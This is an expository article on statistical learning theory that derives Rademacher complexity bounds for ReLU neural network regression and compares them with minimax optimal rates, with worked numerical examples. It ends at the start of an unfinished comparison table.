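# Rademacher complexity bounds and optimal rates for neural network generalisation

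## What are generalisation error, Rademacher complexity and an optimal rate?

The generalisation error of a trained model is the error it makes on new data from the same source as its training data. Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of prediction from samples, aims to bound that error in advance. The bound usually depends on the number of samples and the richness of the set of functions from which training picked the model. Rademacher complexity, named after the mathematician Hans Rademacher, is one measure of that richness, based on how well the functions in the set can match random plus and minus signs. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) describes such methods as among the most widely used tools for estimating generalisation error.

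The minimax optimal rate is the fastest rate at which any method can guarantee that error falls as the number of samples grows. For neural networks fitted to numerical data, the standard Rademacher complexity argument often gives a slower rate.

### The regression problem

In regression a learner receives $n$ pairs $(X_i, Y_i)$, where each input $X_i$ is a point in $d$-dimensional space and each output $Y_i$ is a number. The pairs follow the model

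$$Y_i = h(X_i) + \eta_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

The unknown function $h$ is the regression function, and $\eta_i$ is noise that averages to zero. If $X_i$ is a place and a day of the year, $h$ might be the typical temperature there on that day and $\eta_i$ the departure from it in one particular year. The inputs are drawn independently from a distribution $\mu$ that the learner does not know. For simplicity, we assume they lie in the unit ball.

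The least squares estimator is the function in a chosen class $\mathcal F$ with the smallest average squared error on the data:

$$\hat f_n \in \underset{f \in \mathcal F}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n (f(X_i) - Y_i)^2 .$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is a class of neural networks. The simplest kind has one hidden layer and computes $f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^N a_i\, \sigma(w_i \cdot (x,1))$. Each of the $N$ terms is a neuron, $(x,1)$ is the input with a 1 appended, and $\sigma(t) = \max(t, 0)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The class is limited by the width $N$ and by a bound $M$ on the total weight $\sum_i |a_i| \|w_i\|$. A network can therefore be over-parameterised, with more parameters than there are samples, and still have a small total weight. The theory assumes that the learner finds the exact minimiser, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to find.

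The risk of a function $f$ is its expected squared error on a fresh pair, $L(f) = \mathbb E (f(X) - Y)^2$. Put $Y = h(X) + \eta$ into this and expand the square. The cross term vanishes because the noise averages to zero at every input, which leaves $L(f) = \mathbb E (f(X) - h(X))^2 + V^2$, with $V^2$ the variance of the noise. No predictor can remove $V^2$, so the natural measure of success is the excess risk:

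$$L(\hat f_n) - L(h) = \|\hat f_n - h\|_{L^2(\mu)}^2 .$$

The right-hand side is a squared distance between functions, averaged over the inputs. Some papers report the unsquared distance, so their exponents are half as large for the same result.

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, split the excess risk into two parts:

$$L(\hat f_n) - L(h) = \Big[ L(\hat f_n) - \inf_{f \in \mathcal F} L(f) \Big] + \Big[ \inf_{f \in \mathcal F} L(f) - L(h) \Big].$$

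The first bracket is the estimation error, which arises because the sample is finite. The second is the squared approximation error, the squared distance from $h$ to the closest function in $\mathcal F$, which would remain even with unlimited data.

For example, let $\mathcal F$ contain only the constant functions with values in $[-1,1]$, let $h(x) = x$, and let the inputs be uniform on $[-1,1]$. The best constant is 0, and its squared distance from $h$, the approximation error, is 1/3 whatever the sample size. The least-squares estimate is the average of the $Y_i$, cut off at ±1, so the estimation error is at most $(V^2 + 1/3)/n$. With $V = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, that is about 0.00013. A richer class would reduce the approximation error but would normally increase the estimation error.

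### Rademacher complexity

Fix the sample points and flip a fair coin for each, recording $\xi_i = +1$ or $-1$. Then look for the function in $\mathcal F$ whose values agree best with the signs. The average of this best agreement over all coin flips is the empirical Rademacher complexity. Averaging over the draw of the sample points as well gives the expected version. *Gradient Descent with Projection Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks for Learning Low-Degree Polynomials* (2026) defines the two side by side:

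$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E_{\xi} \Big[ \sup_{f \in \mathcal F} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i f(X_i) \Big], \qquad \mathfrak R(\mathcal F) = \mathbb E_{X} \big[ \widehat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal F) \big].$$

Some authors, including Bartlett and colleagues, put absolute value bars around the sum. This doesn't change the complexity when the class contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$, as the network classes here do.

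A class with a single function has complexity 0, because the function is the same whatever the signs are. The class of all functions with values between −1 and 1 has complexity 1 if the sample points are distinct, because some function in it matches every sign exactly. Such a class can fit noise, so a good fit to the data gives no information about new points.

The constant functions $c \in [-1,1]$ are simple enough to do by hand. Write $\bar\xi$ for the average of the $n$ signs. The agreement between $c$ and the signs is $c\,\bar\xi$, which is largest when $c$ is $+1$ or $-1$ to match the sign of $\bar\xi$. The best agreement is therefore $|\bar\xi|$, and the complexity is the mean of $|\bar\xi|$. With four samples there are 16 equally likely patterns. The signs add up to 0 in six of them, to ±2 in eight and to ±4 in two, so the mean absolute sum is 1.5 and the complexity is $1.5/4 = 0.375$.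 For large $n$ the average $\bar\xi$ is close to a normal variable with standard deviation $1/\sqrt n$, and so

$$\mathfrak R = \mathbb E |\bar\xi| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}} .$$

At $n = 10{,}000$ this is 0.008. The sample points have dropped out of the calculation, so the empirical and expected versions agree.

Rademacher complexity matters for learning because it controls the largest gap, over the whole class, between a sample average and the true expectation, as the next section proves. But even for this tiny class, the complexity at ten thousand samples is 0.008, much larger than the estimation error of about 0.00013 that least squares had over the same class. The complexity shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, while the actual error shrinks like $n^{-1}$.

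### Two classes of target functions

No method can guarantee anything about an arbitrary $h$, so every result assumes that $h$ belongs to some class $\mathcal H$. In *Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU^k neural networks*, Yang and Zhou (2023) study the two classes that matter most for the networks above.

The Hölder class $\mathcal H^\alpha$ contains functions with $\alpha$ bounded derivatives, where $\alpha$ need not be a whole number. If $\alpha = r + \beta$, with $r$ a whole number and $0 < \beta \le 1$, then all partial derivatives up to order $r$ must stay between −1 and 1, and each derivative $g$ of order $r$ must satisfy $|g(x) - g(y)| \le \|x - y\|^\beta$. For $\alpha = 1$, the class contains the functions bounded by 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. An example for $\alpha = 1/2$ is $\sqrt{|x_1|}$, which becomes infinitely steep where the first coordinate $x_1$ is zero.

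The variation space contains the functions that an infinitely wide one-hidden-layer ReLU network can represent with finite total weight. In place of a sum over neurons there is an integral over all unit vectors $v$:

$$f(x) = \int \sigma(v \cdot (x,1)) \, d\nu(v).$$

Here $\nu$ spreads positive and negative weight over the possible neurons. The variation norm of $f$ is the smallest total absolute weight that produces it, and $\mathcal F_\sigma(M)$ denotes the functions with norm at most $M$. For example, $\mathcal F_\sigma(1)$ contains $\tfrac12 |x_1| = \tfrac12 \sigma(x_1) + \tfrac12 \sigma(-x_1)$, which needs two neurons. No $\mathcal F_\sigma(M)$ contains $\sqrt{|x_1|}$, because its slope is unbounded near 0, while a function with norm $M$ has slope at most $M$ since each neuron has slope at most 1. The space of functions with finite variation norm is also called the Barron space. Siegel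 and Xu (2021) note in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths* that the two spaces are equivalent for ReLU networks.

Yang and Zhou proved that the Hölder class $\mathcal H^\alpha$ lies in the variation space $\mathcal F_\sigma(M)$, for some constant $M$, when $\alpha > (d+3)/2$. This condition requires more than 4 derivatives when $d = 5$ and more than 51.5 when $d = 100$. Less smooth functions can only be approximated, and the total weight of the approximating networks must grow as the approximation improves.

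### The minimax rate and metric entropy

The minimax risk over a class $\mathcal H$ is

$$\inf_{\hat f} \; \sup_{h \in \mathcal H} \; \mathbb E \, \|\hat f - h\|_{L^2(\mu)}^2 .$$

The infimum is over all estimators, meaning all ways of turning $n$ samples into a function, and the supremum is over all targets in the class. If this quantity lies between two positive constant multiples of $n^{-a}$, then $n^{-a}$ is the minimax optimal rate. Proving that an estimator is rate-optimal requires an upper bound on its worst-case error and a matching lower bound on the worst-case error of every estimator.

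The size of $\mathcal H$, measured by its metric entropy, determines the rate. The covering number of a class at radius $\varepsilon$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ that together contain it, and the metric entropy is the logarithm of that number. Covering the constants in $[-1,1]$ takes about $1/\varepsilon$ balls, so their entropy is only $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Functions of one variable with slope at most 1 form a far larger class. If we divide the interval into roughly $1/\varepsilon$ cells, we can describe such a function to accuracy $\varepsilon$ by recording whether it goes up or down across each cell. About $2^{1/\varepsilon}$ functions therefore cover the class, and its entropy is of order $1/\varepsilon$.

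When the entropy of a class is of order $\varepsilon^{-p}$, $p$ is called its entropy exponent, and a larger $p$ means a richer class. In $d$ dimensions, functions with slope at most 1 need about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ cells, so they have $p = d$. Extra smoothness allows wider cells, of width $\varepsilon^{1/\alpha}$, so the Hölder class has $p = d/\alpha$. For the variation space, the sharp entropy estimates of Siegel and Xu give $p = 2d/(d+3)$, which is below 2 in every dimension. When $d = 100$, the functions with slope at most 1 have $p = 100$, while the variation space has $p \approx 1.94$.

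Yang and Barron (1999), in *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence*, showed that for bounded regression functions and Gaussian noise the entropy alone determines the minimax rate, provided the class is rich enough (the constants are not). The rate is $\varepsilon_n^2$, where $\varepsilon_n$ solves

$$\varepsilon_n^2 = \frac{\text{metric entropy at radius } \varepsilon_n}{n} .$$

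Roughly, $n$ noisy samples provide about $n\varepsilon^2$ units of information for telling apart functions at distance $\varepsilon$, and the entropy is the amount needed to identify one of them. At distances below $\varepsilon_n$, the samples provide too little information. If the entropy is $\varepsilon^{-p}$, setting the two amounts equal gives a rate of $\varepsilon_n^2 = n^{-2/(2+p)}$.

### What a rate says and what it hides

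A rate of $n^{-a}$ describes how fast the error shrinks as the number of samples $n$ grows. Cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples at $n^{-1/2}$, about 32 times as many at $n^{-2/3}$, and ten times as many at $n^{-1}$. The rate alone does not give the error at any particular $n$, because the error also depends on a constant factor.

Those constants are usually unknown, and they can matter a lot. Zhu (2021), in *Phase transitions in nonparametric regressions*, tracked how they depend on smoothness for functions of one variable. The classical rate for $\alpha$ bounded derivatives (with $\alpha$ a whole number) holds only once $n$ exceeds $\alpha^{2\alpha+1}$, which is 262,144 samples for four derivatives and nearly 49 million for five. With fewer samples, the optimal error is larger than the classical formula suggests, and a learner does better by exploiting less smoothness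 than the function has. These thresholds are order-of-magnitude estimates, because Zhu's bounds hold up to universal constants.

A rate stated "up to logarithmic factors" can leave out a large term. One of Yang and Zhou's regression bounds has a factor of $(\log n)^4$, which is about 7,200 at $n = 10{,}000$ and far outweighs a rate like $n^{-2/3} \approx 0.002$. Some of these factors come from the proof and not from the problem. Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, obtained the minimax rate for Hölder functions by least squares over ReLU networks, with no extra logarithms.

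The number of points needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension $d$. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give the standard example of a grid with spacing 0.01, which needs 100 points on the unit interval and $10^{10}$ in the five-dimensional unit cube. For Hölder classes, this curse of dimensionality makes the exponent in the rate shrink towards zero as $d$ grows, while for the variation space the exponent stays above 1/2 in every dimension. However, the constants in these theorems also depend on $d$, in ways the proofs mostly leave unspecified, so the error can still depend strongly on dimension even when the exponent barely does.

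### One estimator, two rates

For targets in $\mathcal F_\sigma(1)$, Yang and Zhou used Rademacher complexity to prove that least squares over wide ReLU networks with bounded weights has excess risk of order $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithms. In *Nonparametric Regression Using Over-parameterized Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2023), they then improved this to the minimax rate, $n^{-(d+3)/(2d+3)}$. With a million samples in five dimensions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls from 0.001 to about 0.0002. The estimator is essentially the same, with small differences in the weight norm and the noise assumption, so the improvement comes from the proof.

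## How is a Rademacher bound for a neural network proved?

The proof of the $n^{-1/2}$ rate is short, and most of it applies to least squares over any bounded class $\mathcal F$. This general part bounds the excess risk by the squared approximation error plus a multiple of the Rademacher complexity of $\mathcal F$. The structure of the network matters only in the last step, which bounds that complexity.

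The main inequalities come from empirical process theory, which studies how far sample averages differ from their expectations over many functions at once. Truong (2022), in *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning*, traces the use of these inequalities for complex classifiers to Koltchinskii and Panchenko in 2002. Their bounds depend on the margin, a measure of how decisively a classifier gets its training examples right. In the same year, Bartlett and Mendelson developed the theory of Rademacher complexity and gave rules for calculating with it.

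For simplicity, we assume that the outputs $Y_i$ lie in $[-B, B]$, and we clip every network's predictions to this range, so that values above $B$ become $B$ and values below $-B$ become $-B$. The regression function $h$ also lies in this range, so clipping never moves a prediction further from $h$.

### From the learned function to the worst one

Write $L_n(f)$ for the average squared error of $f$ on the data. For any fixed $f$ in $\mathcal F$,

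$$L(\hat f_n) - L(h) = \underbrace{L(\hat f_n) - L_n(\hat f_n)}_{\text{optimism}} + \underbrace{L_n(\hat f_n) - L_n(f)}_{\le\, 0} + \underbrace{L_n(f) - L(f)}_{\text{mean } 0} + \underbrace{L(f) - L(h)}_{\|f-h\|^2_{L^2(\mu)}} .$$

The term marked $\le 0$ is never positive, because $\hat f_n$ has the smallest training error in the class. The term marked "mean 0" vanishes on average over samples, because $f$ does not depend on the data. Choosing $f$ as close to $h$ as the class allows gives

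$$\mathbb E\|\hat f_n - h\|^2_{L^2(\mu)} \le \inf_{f \in \mathcal F}\|f-h\|^2_{L^2(\mu)} + \mathbb E\big[L(\hat f_n) - L_n(\hat f_n)\big].$$

The optimism is the amount by which the training error understates the true error. It does not average to zero, because least squares selects $\hat f_n$ for its low error on the training points.

Which function least squares picks depends on the data in a complicated way. The proof avoids the question by taking the largest gap anywhere in the class:

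$$\mathbb E\big[L(\hat f_n) - L_n(\hat f_n)\big] \le \mathbb E \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big[L(f) - L_n(f)\big].$$

### Symmetrisation

Each $f$ has a loss function $g(Z) = (f(X)-Y)^2$, where $Z = (X,Y)$ is a data pair. Let $\mathcal G$ be the class of these loss functions. Symmetrisation is the inequality

$$\mathbb E \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big[L(f) - L_n(f)\big] \le 2\,\mathfrak R(\mathcal G).$$

The proof imagines a second sample $Z_1', \dots, Z_n'$ from the same source, often called a ghost sample. The true risk $L(f)$ is the expected average loss on the ghost sample. A supremum of averages is at most the average of the suprema, so

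$$\mathbb E \sup_{f}\big[L(f) - L_n(f)\big] \le \mathbb E \sup_{g\in\mathcal G} \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big[g(Z_i') - g(Z_i)\big].$$

For each $i$, we flip a coin and swap $Z_i$ with $Z_i'$ if it lands tails. The swap changes the sign of the $i$-th difference but not the expectation, because $Z_i$ and $Z_i'$ are independent draws from the same distribution. We can therefore multiply each difference by a random sign $\xi_i$. Taking separate suprema over the two samples then bounds the expectation by the sum of two terms, each equal to $\mathfrak R(\mathcal G)$.

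The factor of 2 sometimes accounts for all of the bound's looseness. Take the functions $g(x) = cx$ with $|c| \le 1$, and inputs uniform on $[-1,1]$. The largest gap between expectation and sample average is $|\bar x|$, the absolute value of the sample mean, which averages about 0.0046 at $n = 10{,}000$. The signed inputs $\xi_i x_i$ have the same distribution as the $x_i$, so the complexity is also 0.0046, and the bound is 0.0092.

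### Contraction

After symmetrisation, it remains to bound the Rademacher complexity of the losses, but the known bounds are for the networks. The contraction inequality relates the two. If a function $\psi$ has slope at most $\Lambda$ in absolute value, applying it to every function in a class multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most $\Lambda$. This still holds when $\psi$ differs between sample points, as it does here, where $\psi_i(t) = (t - Y_i)^2$.

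One can prove it one point at a time. Fix all the signs except the last, and let $A(f)$ be the contribution of the other points. Averaging over the last sign gives

$$\tfrac12\sup_{f}\big[A(f) + \psi_n(f(X_n))\big] + \tfrac12\sup_{g}\big[A(g) - \psi_n(g(X_n))\big] \le \tfrac12 \sup_{f,g}\big[A(f) + A(g) + \Lambda\,|f(X_n) - g(X_n)|\big].$$

Swapping $f$ and $g$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so we can assume that $f(X_n) \ge g(X_n)$ and drop the absolute value. The right-hand side then splits back into the expression on the left, with $\Lambda t$ in place of $\psi_n(t)$. Repeating this for every point proves the inequality.

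When $t$ and $Y_i$ both lie in $[-B,B]$, the slope $2|t - Y_i|$ is at most $4B$. Hence $\mathfrak R(\mathcal G) \le 4B\,\mathfrak R(\mathcal F)$, and the three steps together give

$$\mathbb E\|\hat f_n - h\|^2_{L^2(\mu)} \le \inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\|f-h\|^2_{L^2(\mu)} + 8B\,\mathfrak R(\mathcal F).$$

Gaussian noise breaks the assumption that the outputs are bounded. Yang and Zhou expand the square so that the noise appears only in a separate term, the average of $\eta_i (\hat f_n(X_i) - h(X_i))$. That term measures how well the class can match Gaussian noise, and a rule from Bartlett and Mendelson bounds it by the Rademacher complexity times $\log n$. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, assume bounded noise, which avoids the $\log n$ factor.

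The bound so far applies to the average over samples. Changing one data pair moves the largest gap by at most $4B^2/n$, so McDiarmid's inequality implies that the gap is rarely far from its average. With $B = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the largest gap exceeds its average by more than 0.061 in at most one sample in a hundred.

### The complexity of a one-hidden-layer network

For the networks of the previous section, with total weight at most $M$, the remaining calculation takes a few lines. Write $\tilde X_i = (X_i, 1)$. Since $\sigma(ct) = c\,\sigma(t)$ for $c \ge 0$, we can move the length of each inner weight into the outer one and treat every neuron as a unit vector $v$. The agreement between a network and the signs is a weighted sum of the agreements of its neurons, and the absolute weights add up to at most $M$. It is therefore largest when the network spends its whole budget on the single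 best neuron:

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i f(X_i) \le M \sup_{\|v\|=1}\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i\,\sigma(v\cdot\tilde X_i)\Big| .$$

The bound no longer depends on the width $N$, because extra neurons do not help a network match random signs if they must share the same total weight.

What remains is the complexity of one neuron. Removing the absolute value costs a factor of 2, and contraction removes $\sigma$, whose slope is at most 1. The best $v$ then points along the sum of the signed inputs, which gives

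$$\mathbb E_\xi \sup_{\|v\|=1}\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i\,\sigma(v\cdot\tilde X_i)\Big| \le 2\,\mathbb E_\xi\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i\tilde X_i\Big\| \le 2\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\|\tilde X_i\|^2} \le 2\sqrt{2n}.$$

The middle inequality holds because the signs are independent, so the cross terms in the squared length average to zero. The last inequality assumes that the inputs lie in the unit ball. The complexity is thus at most $2\sqrt2\,M/\sqrt n$, or 0.28 for $M = 10$ and $n = 10{,}000$. Clipping has slope at most 1, so by contraction it does not raise the complexity.

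### Deeper networks

With several hidden layers, the natural measure of size is a product of the layers' norms. If $A_0, \dots, A_L$ are the weight matrices, each including its bias column, and $\|A\|$ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $A$, Yang and Zhou define

$$\kappa = \|A_L\| \prod_{\ell=0}^{L-1}\max\{\|A_\ell\|, 1\}$$

and require $\kappa \le M$. (Here $L$ is the number of hidden layers and not the risk.) One can remove the layers one by one, as above, but each removal costs a factor of 2 for the absolute value, so the bound contains $2^L$. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro obtained a bound of this exponential kind in 2015. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky replaced it in 2017 with one that grows only polynomially in the depth. They used covering numbers and the spectral norm of each layer, the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector.

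Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, improved the dependence further, to the square root of the depth. The idea is to remove the layers inside an exponential. Let $S$ be the largest value of $\sum_i \xi_i f(X_i)$ over the class. For any $\lambda > 0$,

$$\mathbb E S \le \frac1\lambda \log \mathbb E\, e^{\lambda S} \le \frac1\lambda\log\Big(2^L \cdot 2(d+1)\, e^{\lambda^2M^2n/2}\Big) = \frac{L\log 2 + \log(2(d+1))}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda M^2 n}{2}.$$

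Each layer still costs a factor of 2, but the logarithm turns $2^L$ into a term proportional to $L$, and choosing the best $\lambda$ turns that into a square root. The factor $d+1$ counts the input coordinates, including the constant 1. Later papers use a slightly looser form, which Yang and Zhou state for inputs in $[-1,1]^d$:

$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal F) \le \frac{M\sqrt{2\,(L + 2 + \log(d+1))}}{\sqrt n}.$$

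For $M = 10$, one hidden layer, $d = 9$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the square root in the numerator is $\sqrt{2(3 + 2.30)} \approx 3.26$, and the bound is about 0.33. Ten hidden layers raise it only to 0.53, whereas a factor of 2 per layer would have multiplied it by 512. Jiao and colleagues count the output layer in the depth and have a larger constant, so their bound for the same network with one hidden layer is 0.50.

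The error bound multiplies the complexity by $8B$, so with $B = 1$ a complexity of 0.33 gives an estimation term of 2.6. This is larger than the squared error of predicting 0 everywhere, which is at most 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 takes about 6.8 million samples. The bound can also depend on depth through $M$, since a network with ten hidden layers and a norm of 2 in every layer has $\kappa = 2^{11} = 2048$.

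Several papers have tried to remove the remaining dependence on depth:

- *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) replaced the square root of the depth with the square root of a sum that has one term per layer. Each term is at most 1, so the sum can stay small in a deep network if the terms shrink quickly.
- *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gave a size-independent bound that needs only the Frobenius norm of the first layer (the root of the sum of its squared entries) and the spectral norms of the others. It builds on a result for a simpler class, where the number of samples needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ under a norm bound $b$ is exponential in $(b/\varepsilon)^2$. A matching lower bound shows that this cost is real. With $b/\varepsilon = 5$ it is around $2^{25}$, or 33 million samples, ignoring constants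 in the exponent.
- Truong reports a bound for ReLU networks that does not depend on the depth at all. The inequality for each layer, however, compares the class with a larger one that also contains the absolute values of its functions, so a proof still has to control the complexity of that larger class.

None of this can improve the dependence on $n$. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, proved a lower bound for ReLU networks of

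$$\widehat{\mathfrak R}(\mathcal F) \ge \frac{M s}{2\sqrt{2n}},$$

where $s$ is the largest root-mean-square value of any input coordinate. The reason is simple. Two neurons can compute $\tfrac M2(\sigma(x_j) - \sigma(-x_j)) = \tfrac M2 x_j$, and the agreement of a linear function with random signs is already of order $n^{-1/2}$. In the example above, with $s = 1$, the lower bound is 0.035, about a ninth of the upper bound. Any faster rate therefore has to come from the other steps of the proof.

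### Adding the approximation error

The approximation error depends on the target. Suppose first that $h$ lies in the variation space, with norm $\gamma$. Then $h$ is an average over infinitely many neurons, and we can approximate it by drawing $N$ of them at random, with probability proportional to their absolute weight, and giving each an outer weight of $\pm\gamma/N$. This random network's output at $x$ has mean $h(x)$ and variance at most $2\gamma^2/N$, because no neuron's output exceeds $\sqrt2$ on the unit ball. Some draw has squared error no larger than the average over draws, so there is a network with $N$ neurons, total weight at most $\gamma$ and squared error at most $2\gamma^2/N$.

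Yang and Zhou strengthen this by swapping roles in the symmetrisation argument, treating the random neurons as the sample and the inputs as the functions. The unsquared error is then of order $\gamma/\sqrt N$ at every input simultaneously.

Setting $M = \gamma$ and adding the two errors gives a bound of the form

$$\mathbb E\|\hat f_n - h\|^2_{L^2(\mu)} \lesssim \frac{\gamma^2}{N} + \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt n},$$

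up to logarithms and a factor that depends on $B$. An estimate with the same two terms appears in the work of E, Ma and Wu (2018), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Two-layer Neural Networks*. They call it a priori because it depends on the norm of the target and not on the trained weights, which one knows only after training. They describe their rates as nearly optimal because they match those of Monte Carlo sampling, the estimation of an average from random draws. This is a weaker sense of "optimal" than minimax. Once $N$ reaches $\sqrt n$, or 100 neurons for 10,000 samples, the approximation term is no larger in order than the estimation term, and adding neurons beyond that does no harm to the bound.

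For Hölder targets outside the variation space, the weight bound $M$ has to grow with $n$, and the estimation error grows with it. Yang and Zhou showed that wide networks approximate such functions with squared error of order $M^{-4\alpha/(d+3-2\alpha)}$. Setting this equal to $M/\sqrt n$ gives

$$M = n^{\frac{d+3-2\alpha}{2(d+3+2\alpha)}}, \qquad \mathbb E\|\hat f_n - h\|^2_{L^2(\mu)} \lesssim n^{-\frac{2\alpha}{d+3+2\alpha}}\log n .$$

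Jiao and colleagues balance the same terms using an older, weaker approximation theorem and get a rate of $n^{-\alpha/(d+1+2\alpha)}$. For functions with slope at most 1 in five dimensions, the exponent is 1/8 with the older theorem and 1/5 with the newer one. At a million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, the errors are 0.18 and 0.063. The complexity bound has the same order in both proofs, so the difference comes entirely from the approximation theorems. Both exponents are below the minimax value of 2/7.

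### Why the route is popular

The main advantage is that the estimation error does not depend on the width. A network with 1,000 neurons and nine inputs has 11,000 parameters, more than the 10,000 samples in the example, and bounds based on counting parameters give little information there. The norm bound is 0.33 at any width. The proof for targets in the variation space requires only that the width be at least of order $n^{d/(2d+6)}$, about 32 neurons here.

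This is useful only if the weights of wide networks stay small, and Jiao and colleagues give some evidence that they can. They trained networks with two hidden layers and a smooth activation function (tanh) to solve a differential equation with a known solution, and imposed no limit on the weights. Raising the width from 16 to 512 multiplied the number of parameters by 785, from 337 to 264,705, but multiplied the median norm product $\kappa$ by only 3.8. The median error fell from 1.3% to 0.1%. The experiment covered a single smooth problem in two dimensions. The theorems also need a limit on $\kappa$ that holds for every network in the class, and measuring trained networks does not establish one.

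The route also needs little new work for each application, since an author can cite the complexity bound and prove only an approximation theorem. Liu, Mao and Xu (2025) did this in a short final section of *Integral Representations of Sobolev Spaces via ReLU^k Activation Function*, and obtained an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ for networks that solve an elliptic differential equation. Maiale and colleagues instead used the complexity bound to show that networks with small weights cannot approximate every smooth function well.

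## How far does the bound fall short, and which steps lose the difference?

The shortfall is the gap between the rate a Rademacher proof gives and the minimax rate for the same targets. The minimax rate depends only on the metric entropy of the target class, so we derive it first.

### The best achievable rate

Suppose that the class $\mathcal H$ has metric entropy $\log \mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ of order $\varepsilon^{-p}$, and that the noise is Gaussian with variance $V^2$. The lower bound of Yang and Barron reduces estimation to identification. Choose $K$ functions in $\mathcal H$, any two of them at least $\delta$ apart, and pick one at random as the target. An estimator that always came within $\delta/2$ of the target would also identify it, since no other candidate could be closer. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, limits how often anyone can identify it from the data:

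$$\mathbb P(\text{wrong candidate}) \ge 1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log K}.$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the target and the $n$ samples, which measures how much the samples reveal about the target.

To bound $I$, cover $\mathcal H$ with $\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$, and mix the data distributions of their centres in equal shares. The information $I$ is at most the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how well data can distinguish two distributions) between a candidate's data distribution and this mixture. One of the centres lies within $\varepsilon$ of the candidate. Its share of the mixture is $1/\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$, which contributes at most $\log \mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ to the divergence, and its distance from the candidate contributes at most $\varepsilon^2/(2V^2)$ per sample. Hence

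$$I \le \log \mathcal N(\varepsilon) + \frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2V^2}.$$

We choose $\varepsilon$ to make the two terms equal. Up to constants, $\varepsilon^{-p} = n\varepsilon^2$, so $\varepsilon = n^{-1/(2+p)}$, and then $I \le 2\log\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$. If $\log K = 4\log\mathcal N(\varepsilon) + 2\log 2$, Fano's inequality implies that the guess is wrong at least half the time, so every estimator has expected squared error at least $\delta^2/8$ for some target. Since the entropy grows like a power of $1/\delta$, the class contains $K$ such functions at a separation $\delta$ only a constant factor smaller than $\varepsilon$. The error is therefore at least of order $\varepsilon^2 = n^{-2/(2+p)}$.

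The same mixture gives the upper bound when it is used to predict the observations one at a time, each from the ones before. By the inequality above, its total excess loss over all $n$ observations is at most $2\log\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$, so the average per observation is again of order $\varepsilon^2$. For bounded functions, these predictions can be turned into an estimate of $h$ with a squared error of that order. This estimator is impractical to compute because the mixture contains exponentially many functions, but its existence proves that the rate is achievable.

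The argument gives far too small a lower bound for small classes. For example, the constant functions with values in $[-1,1]$ have entropy $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so quadrupling the entropy requires $\delta = \varepsilon^4$. *Characterizing the minimax rate of nonparametric regression under bounded star-shaped constraints* (Prasadan and Neykov, 2024) instead uses a local entropy, which counts how many functions at separation $\varepsilon/c$, for a fixed constant $c$, fit inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in the class. For the constant functions, this number does not depend on $\varepsilon$, so balancing it against $n\varepsilon^2$ gives the correct rate of $1/n$.

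For the Hölder class, $p = d/\alpha$ gives the minimax rate

$$n^{-\frac{2\alpha}{d+2\alpha}} .$$

Jiao and colleagues prove the lower bound by dividing the unit cube into $m^d$ cells and placing a small bump in some of them. For functions with slope at most 1, a bump can be about $1/m$ high. With $d = 3$, $n = 100{,}000$ and $m = 10$, there are 1,000 cells with about 100 samples each, and the bumps are about 0.1 high. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the average of 100 observations has a standard error of 0.1, the same as the bump height. The data are therefore barely enough to tell which cells contain a bump, so the squared error of any estimator is at least of order $0.1^2 = 0.01$, which equals $n^{-2/5}$.

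For the variation space, Siegel and Xu proved that the best description of a function by $N$ bits has an error of order $N^{-\frac12 - \frac{3}{2d}}$. Solving for $N$ gives the entropy exponent $p = 2d/(d+3)$, and the minimax rate is

$$n^{-\frac{d+3}{2d+3}} .$$

The $\frac12$ in the description error comes from the sampling argument of the previous section, in which roughly $\varepsilon^{-2}$ neurons are enough for accuracy $\varepsilon$ in any dimension. This keeps $p$ below 2 and the rate faster than $n^{-1/2}$. The extra $3/(2d)$ depends on the smoothness of the neuron. It drops to $1/(2d)$ for neurons that jump from 0 to 1 and rises to $5/(2d)$ for squared ReLUs.

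*Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (Parhi and Nowak, 2021) obtains the same rate for an equivalent function space. It also shows that networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights, attain this rate up to logarithmic factors if training finds a global minimum.

### The two rates side by side

Yang and Zhou applied the proof of the previous section to both classes. They note that the resulting rates are worse than the optimal ones. Up to logarithms:

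| Targets | Minimax rate | Rate from the global Rademacher bound |
|---|---|---|
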